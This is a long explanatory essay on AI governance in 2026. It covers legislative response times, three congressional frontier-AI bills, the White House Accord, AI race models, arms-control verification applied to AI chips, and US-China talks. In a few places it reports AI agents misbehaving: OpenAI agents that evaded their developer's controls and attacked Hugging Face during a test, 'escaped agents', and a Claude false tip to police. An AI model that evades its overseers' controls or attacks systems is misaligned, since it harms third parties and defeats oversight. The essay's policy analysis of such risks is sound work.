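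The law is often unclear. Many people recognized at once that the declaration of martial law in South Korea was irregular, but most disputed orders are less obvious, and judges may disagree about them for years. Forethought lists as open questions which laws the AI must follow, how it should judge whether an action would break them, and in which settings the duty should apply. A model that refuses too readily could paralyze a lawful operation, but one that accepts its user's account of the facts could help with an illegal one, because someone planning a coup will naturally describe it as a defense of the constitution.

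Whoever trains the model would also gain influence over what officials can do. If a developer decided in private what the model would refuse, the state would face a new check on its power that nobody oversaw. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the limits in public and letting courts review them. The easiest version to defend is a narrow one, in which a model could refuse a short list of flagrant acts, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting, and refer doubtful orders to a human lawyer while keeping a record of them. Refusing to act is also less dangerous than acting against the government, which nobody could safely allow an AI to do based on its own legal opinion.

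### Why people feel they lose control

Citizens may accept AI in government because it works well, and only later notice that they can no longer challenge it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) call this "failure by success" and test how people react to it. They showed short scenarios to members of an online panel in the United Kingdom and analyzed the answers of 1,198 people, who resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

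Each participant read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each scenario. The first described how officials do the work now, and the second described AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different warning: that the government would become dependent on AI as its human expertise faded, that people could not effectively contest AI decisions, or that nobody could properly assess how the AI reached them. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

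When the scenario mentioned only benefits, average trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of losing control over it also rose, by 0.36 from 4.14. A government that measured only satisfaction with its services would have missed the second change.

The warnings had a much larger effect. The average sense of losing control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level in the scenarios without AI. The share of people who felt a lack of control rose from 45 to 82 percent when the scenario mentioned dependence on AI. About two-thirds or more of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

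The experiment measured feelings, which can differ from actual control. A citizen may feel powerless before a human office with a good appeals process, or comfortable with an automated one that is making unnoticed errors. The comparison was uneven because the researchers warned people about the faults of AI but not of human officials, who can also be slow, biased and hard to challenge. Participants reacted to descriptions a few paragraphs long rather than to years of dealing with a real system.

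The largest gap is that no scenario offered a remedy. The researchers told some people that they could not contest a decision, but never told anyone that a human official would reconsider it within a week, or that a court could stop the whole program. A follow-up study could add such promises and test whether they restore people's sense of control. But a promise of review might reassure people even if the reviewers approved every decision the software made, so a government would also have to publish how often appeals succeed and whether it corrects the same error for people who never appealed.

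## Whether institutions can act in time

A government can have a mandate from the public and answer to it, yet still act too late. State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, says this requires legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent, and the organizational strength to get things done. Watney's example of failure is a loophole that the United States accidentally left in its enforcement of chip export controls for months.

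### Four parts of response time

A government's response has four parts, and any of them can cause the delay:

| Part | What has to happen | A slow example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone recognizes the problem | Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses a response | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |
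| Carrying out | Officials put the decision into practice | The AI Act, from entry into force to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 24 months |
| Correcting | Officials find and fix their own mistakes | Australia's Robodebt, from the first rulings against it to the government's concession | More than 2 years |

A government acts in time if it notices a danger, decides what to do and does it before the danger causes serious harm. Being able to correct rules also matters, because early rules for a new technology are often wrong. According to Watney, two or three years ago AI safety researchers mostly wanted developers to include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted from them. Many now want it left out, because it can also teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring the earlier approach would now need changing.

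The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and they added such rules before the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. The Commission could not fine the developers of these models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

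By 2024, lawmakers were plainly regulating a different technology from the one they had started work on in 2021. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing power 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown more than 3,000-fold in the 39 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force. This growth is in what goes into AI, and models do not become 3,000 times as capable as a result.

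Speeding up a short stage of a government's response saves little time. Suppose a government takes 2 months to notice a danger, 24 to pass a law, and 18 to hire staff and write the detailed rules, for a total of 44 months. Noticing the danger twice as fast would save one month. If the staff and legal powers were already in place, the government might decide and act within two or three months of noticing.

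### Radical Optionality

This is the main idea of Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and they want governments to build expertise, information channels and legal powers now, while leaving most of the substantive rules open. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
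2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to oversee it will take years, so governments cannot wait until it exists.

Many people who disagree about AI could accept the first three assumptions. Winter and Bullock point out that even a committed libertarian would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The plan depends most on the fourth assumption, which also creates a difficulty for it. If capacity takes four years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, a government that starts now will be only half ready. That is still better than not starting, but the government would need some substantive rules before it was fully prepared to write them.

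The measures are fairly modest. Companies would report sensitive information to a federal agency and publish the rest. Employees could disclose serious dangers even when no one had broken a law. This would fill a gap, because a company that gave no warning before releasing a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would probably have broken no law. Governments would also pay for model testing, help developers protect their systems from theft, and hire more experts than they currently need.

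The plan is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit because, they argue, even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. Actual spending is far lower. Watney estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would cost about $84 million a year, and blames inertia and low political priority for the failure to fund it. Bullock (2026) notes that its British counterpart gets ten times CAISI's funding.

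Governments can also abandon their preparations. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### When keeping options open becomes an excuse

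Waiting another month will nearly always bring better evidence, so there is nearly always a case for leaving the rules open. Meanwhile, the options get worse as more people come to depend on the technology (the Collingridge dilemma). One reader of AI Frontiers, which published a short version of the essay, objected that optionality "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option".

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they do not say what evidence would show this. A government could name that evidence in advance to guard against endless postponement, since a company that wants no rules can otherwise support "optionality" indefinitely.

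Amodei thinks the time for binding rules has already come. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that measures to preserve options "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He worries that even governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. His main evidence is Mythos Preview, which he cites as a reason for binding tests and a power to block releases. Winter and Bullock had cited it two months earlier as a reason for whistleblower protections. So they disagree largely about timing. Their approaches are compatible, because an agency cannot run binding tests without the experts and information that Winter and Bullock want it to have.

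Their plan is weakest on decision-making. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents, a danger the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon had made concrete. That is a good reason to limit such powers, but a government that has excellent information and no lawful way to act on it quickly may watch a disaster develop, or improvise with powers Congress meant for something else.

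### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that ordinary institutions are running out of time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers may invent new methods within months, but companies must then turn them into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must rearrange their work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

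AI will probably be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of sepsis-prediction software that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI spreads this slowly, regulators can learn from small failures before they face large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over drastic measures to keep powerful models in a few hands.

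Events in 2026 partly fit this account. The Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, and companies and governments changed their practices afterwards. New drugs still need clinical trials, even if AI suggests them quickly.

But two of the year's main dangers did not depend on slow-moving organizations adopting AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the prototype. A criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital uses AI. Adoption has also been fast among AI developers, where it most affects the pace of progress. Amodei wrote in June that models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now produced most of the big developers' code. Slow adoption elsewhere gives institutions time to deal with lost jobs or biased software, but much less protection against escaped agents and cyberattacks.

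In a joint statement in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project that AI would not be a normal technology if systems able to do nearly everything people can do arrived within the next few years. Both sides also wanted governments to get better at tracking what happens inside AI companies. The two sides still disagree about how likely such systems are, but governments can prepare without settling that question. Watney compares this to buying a fire extinguisher without expecting your house to burn down.

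A slow transition could also weaken the institutions that have to manage it. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects several years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and considers those years the most dangerous. Mass unemployment among office workers or a conflict between countries with unequal access to AI could leave politicians angry, distracted and short of good advice just as they face the hardest decisions. Leicht does not estimate how likely this is, but the possibility means that extra years help only if governments still work well during them.

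### Powers that wait for a trigger

A legislature can save time by passing a law in advance that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. Officials can then act without a new vote. Choosing the event is the difficult part.

Anthropic has privately offered Congress a draft of such a law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

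Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. A precise trigger protects companies from arbitrary orders. But the Hugging Face attack probably would not have met this one, because the agents did little damage even though they evaded their developer's controls. A law could instead use two thresholds, a low one to start an investigation and a high one to let officials block the model.

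The 72-hour deadline is also less strict than it looks, because the evaluators would examine models only periodically. If they did so every six months, a new danger would exist for three months on average before the next assessment began.

Officials also need a practical way to carry out an order. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a bill introduced in July would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. This would be useful whatever trigger Congress chose, although a shutdown order cannot stop copies already stolen.

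### Expiry dates and delegated rules

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan whose override of state AI laws would have expired after three years. The year before, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar override, originally set for ten years, that would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

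Lawmakers can renew a temporary power out of habit. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful safety rule can also lapse because a divided legislature fails to renew it. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Drafters should therefore assume that Congress will do nothing, and put expiry dates on the provisions that would be most dangerous to keep by accident.

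A legislature that delegates rule-making to an agency doesn't have to pass a new law each time the technology changes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold if the bill had allowed it, but under the bill as passed, only the legislature could have done so.

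American agencies are not always quick either. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. Agencies can move faster if Congress lets them skip public consultation, but people then lose their chance to object before a rule takes effect. A reasonable compromise would let an agency change technical definitions immediately and consult the public afterwards, with the change expiring after a year unless the agency confirmed it.

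### Three bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
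| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main approach | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards, and developer liability for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt".

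Congress drafted these proposals quickly by its own standards. LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support legislation because of Mythos's cyber abilities. The Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared on June 4, and part of it became the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Passing a bill is much harder. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed by January 3, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

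Even then, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the next Congress passed it by July 2027, which would be quick for such a large law, those measures would start by January 2029. At the growth rates the Centre for Future Generations cites, computing power multiplied by efficiency would rise another 40- to 60-fold during those 18 months. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of AI starting to improve itself in a repeating loop within 12 to 24 months.

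Part of the wait may be unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a similar federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist, so a regulator that enforced them immediately would have to improvise the methods.

The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halt orders. But if the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have this power long before there are evaluators inside the companies to find dangerous models. Congress could fix this by having the evaluators start before the other delayed measures. Evaluators can read a company's internal test results before anyone has agreed on a safety standard, and what they learn would help the agency write one.

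### The White House Accord

The executive branch has moved faster. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the developers comply, auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, without any vote in Congress.

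Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company can hire an auditor by the deadline and still limit what the auditor sees, and the next president could drop the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. While the accord remains voluntary, its main value may be as a trial. If the auditors publish which methods worked and what the companies refused to show them, Congress could write better requirements and perhaps shorten the 18-month wait.

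### Laws kept ready for a crisis

Congress can pass major laws quickly after a shock. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Watney expects AI policy to change in similar bursts, perhaps after a large cyberattack. In a crisis, legislators take whatever proposals are at hand, so a carefully drafted bill could be useful later even if it fails this year.

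Having a bill ready shortens only the time it takes to decide. Leicht warns that a wake-up call may come too late for governments to build the capacity to respond. Congress could pass the SAFE AI Act within weeks of a disaster, but the government could not recruit evaluators, get them security clearances and train them that fast. Hiring evaluators is the part of the response that most needs an early start, and Congress can fund it through CAISI's budget without first agreeing on any of the three bills.

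## Limits that rival states can trust

A government controls only the developers within its reach, however quickly it acts. If it slows them down while a rival state carries on, it makes its own launch safer but raises the chance that the rival launches first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch by the leading country carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a launch by its rival carries a 40 percent risk, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of launching first. The total risk is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40, or 24 percent. The leader then adopts strict rules that cut its own risk to 5 percent but also cut its chance of launching first to 40 percent. The total risk rises to 26 percent. If the rival adopts rules that cut its risk to 5 percent too, the total falls to 5 percent.

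In this example, strict rules in one country still lower the total risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below 54 percent. But most of the benefit comes from a limit that both sides keep, which is the goal of Amodei's third step. Neither side is likely to keep it for long without verification, meaning a way to check the other's compliance without relying on its word.

### Racing to the Precipice

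Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition can make developers take risks that none of them would take alone. Their model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
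- That AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams usually differ in skill by more than any of them could gain by cutting safety.

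In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong teams are more careful. If every team knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a narrow lead means few precautions. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

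| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging projects and building trust. Surprisingly, they also find that knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. When they also know each other's, two strong teams can discover that they are nearly equal and both cut corners on safety.

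But with an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, full openness is safer than private knowledge. The only consistent result is that complete ignorance is safest, and developers cannot choose that. In 2013 researchers knew so little about how to build AI that they were effectively ignorant of their own abilities, but today's developers test their models constantly.

### Races that luck can decide

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states whose chances depend on their scores, k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

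probability that state 1 wins = e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With m at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning. With m at 6, the chance is 65 percent. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100 percent and the model approaches the earlier one.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because states have more reason to sacrifice safety when a lead is more likely to matter. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities is harmful. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, rivals that are far apart learn that they need not race, and close rivals gain too little from cutting corners.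 The warning about openness therefore assumes that the rivals are bitter, that they are nearly level, and that a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Nobody knows how decisive a race for transformative AI would be. Decisiveness would be very high if a lead of a few weeks let one side's AI improve itself beyond anyone's reach, and low if competitors always caught up within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that predictable progress is a sign of high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 American officials could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they were less willing to wait for safety checks.

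The paper's account of the 1950s missile race is less convincing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the model, a state that discovers such a wide lead can relax, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles.

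In an extension of the model, both the winner's and the loser's precautions matter. This fits AI better, because a developer that loses the race can still cause an accident during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each state's caution then puts only that state at a disadvantage but protects both. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each invests 45 percent less in safety than it would if only the winner's precautions counted (unless it would otherwise have chosen full safety).

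Neither model includes a treaty. Knowing how capable a rival is can increase danger, but this is different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether a state complies.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. For a deal to work, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that a state prefers to comply, but what they learn must not help the other side much in a war.

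The first requirement depends on what a state expects to gain and lose by cheating. Suppose a deal is worth 20 units to a state. A secret weapons program would cost it 2 units and have a 10 percent chance of success. Success would be worth 100 units but would reveal the cheating and end the deal. Before counting the possible loss of the deal, cheating has an expected gain of 8 units. If inspectors detect a failed program with probability p, the state loses the 20 units with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. It will comply if 20 × (0.1 + 0.9p) is at least 8, which means p must be at least one third.

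If every inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also endanger the inspected state, no deal is possible, even though both sides would benefit from one. More trust or goodwill would not necessarily help, because the inspected state may have an honest reason to refuse. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had ended its banned weapons programs. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

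States can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting only what they can see from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count.

The nuclear test ban followed the same pattern. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a ban on all tests came down to how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

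### Inspectors outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles and could visit declared sites at short notice.

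The most difficult site was a factory at Votkinsk in Russia. It made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived outside the factory for 13 years. They checked any vehicle leaving the gate that was large enough to hold an SS-20, and could X-ray part of the missile inside, but they could not enter the factory to study how the Soviets built missiles. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

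This arrangement worked because the inspectors only needed to know what came out of the factory, not what happened inside. Missiles are large and countable, and since the treaty banned the whole class, a single SS-20 at the gate would have proved a violation.

Verification can reveal that a rival is cheating, but it cannot force the rival to stop, and it did not make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty permanent. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

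### Counting chips and checking what they compute

Rival states could track AI chips in some of the ways they track missiles. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, and satellites can see its buildings and cooling equipment. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and satellite images can't show which they are doing.

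*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that agreements to limit a technology with both civilian and military uses are hardest to reach when outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Detecting a violation then requires close inspection, which also exposes a great deal of other sensitive information. AI may be an extreme case, because a data center can contain a company's trade secrets, its customers' data and military software, and a dishonest inspector might steal the AI model itself.

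Researchers have looked for an equivalent of the gate at Votkinsk. One method comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model:

1. While a developer trains a model, its chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's current state. Nobody can reconstruct the model from a fingerprint, but any later change to the records would show.
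2. The developer declares how it trained the model, and stores the data and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random. The developer repeats them on a computer that both sides trust, and the results must match the fingerprints.

Random checks can catch false reports without exposing much of a developer's training. If a developer lied about 1 percent of its training, a check of 300 randomly chosen segments would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that it lied about.

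Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several largely independent kinds of verification, so that the system can survive if one fails. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a determined government. Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with.

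The limit determines how intrusive verification must be. A cap on only the largest training runs requires states to watch a modest number of huge sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, proposed a much stricter treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would also require states to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers that could sit in a closet.

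Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap on computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as the Centre for Future Generations' figures suggest, a developer can train an equally capable model three years later with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. States would have to keep lowering the cap and inspect ever smaller sites, so an agreement on chips can give them time but becomes harder to verify the longer it lasts.

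### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Verification is practical when a dangerous technology needs large facilities that only a few organizations can afford. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a dangerous technology didn't need such facilities.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they could not uninvent the technology if they did. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they could have been made from common materials, but they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

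The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems that require all of them to cooperate.
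- People's motives vary so much that somebody would use almost any means of destruction.

Bostrom's general remedies correspond to the first two features. Preventive policing would let governments detect and stop nearly anyone before they carried out an attack, and global governance would let the world make every state comply with essential rules.

Preventive policing would have to be extremely thorough. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city. That is 8,000 people worldwide, and if police stopped 99.9 percent of them, the other eight would still destroy a city each. Bostrom therefore imagines a device that everyone must wear, which sends video and sound to computers that look for signs of an attack. Preventing a race between two governments would still require global governance, since each could exempt its own project from this surveillance.

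These remedies could also produce a permanent tyranny, because a ruler who can see every plot can suppress every opponent. Bryan Caplan, an economist, argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that world government would make totalitarian rule more durable. Past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer countries, and under a world government there would be no such countries.

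Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim that the world should adopt his remedies now. His hypothesis is conditional, and he does not show that any possible technology would destroy civilization by default. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as devastation, global surveillance makes sense only if it reduces the risk of devastation by more than it increases the risk of tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of either change.

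A less drastic option is for governments to monitor scarce ingredients instead of people, as nuclear inspectors do with enriched uranium. Governments could monitor large collections of AI chips in a similar way, as long as dangerous models need them. If such a model could run on a home computer, governments would face a choice much closer to the one Bostrom describes.

### One world project or several

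A world government might also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one:

1. The project can align its systems, and its governing board decides whose instructions they follow.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
3. For a time, nobody else has anything comparable. The project could disarm other armies, or stop other countries from developing superintelligence.
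4. Whatever happens next is the project's choice, even if it chooses to give its power away.

Every step could fail. If progress hits bottlenecks or competitors are only months behind, the third step is doubtful. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could seize it. Other countries might also restrain the leader by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

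The note draws some tentative conclusions for anyone who takes this possibility seriously. A coalition of democratic governments would be a better choice to run the project than a company or a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement should be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed in advance, because a country might otherwise outvote the rest by making copies of its digital citizens. Countries outside the project should get major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

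There is a strong case for preferring a coalition to a single ruler, but a weaker one for leaving out the rest of the world. Forethought measures representation by orders of magnitude, so going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. That result depends on the choice of scale, since the last step adds far more people than all the earlier ones combined. Forethought's better argument is the practical one that the United States would be unlikely to join a project in which it had to give up so much power.

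A single project would reduce the danger of racing. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety. Several competing projects can check one another's claims and prevent any one from dominating, but each has a reason to hurry. The better choice depends largely on whether accidents or concentrated power are the greater danger, and on how long a lead would last. Competition preserves the balance of power if rivals can catch up, but if the first project wins everything, competition makes the launch more dangerous without protecting anyone for long.

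A coalition of democracies would exclude China, however, so it would not be a single world project. The race between American companies might end while the race between the two blocs continued, perhaps with greater hostility. The note warns that excluded countries might steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack. The coalition would therefore still need an agreement with China and a way to verify it. If verification worked well, the coalition would be less necessary, because separate projects could hold one another to the same limits.

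### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far they have agreed on very little that either could verify. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. The countries also held their first AI dialogue that month. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump meanwhile publicly rejected guardrails.

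The White House announced the results of Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping on September 25. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and have a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, still calls it AI. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

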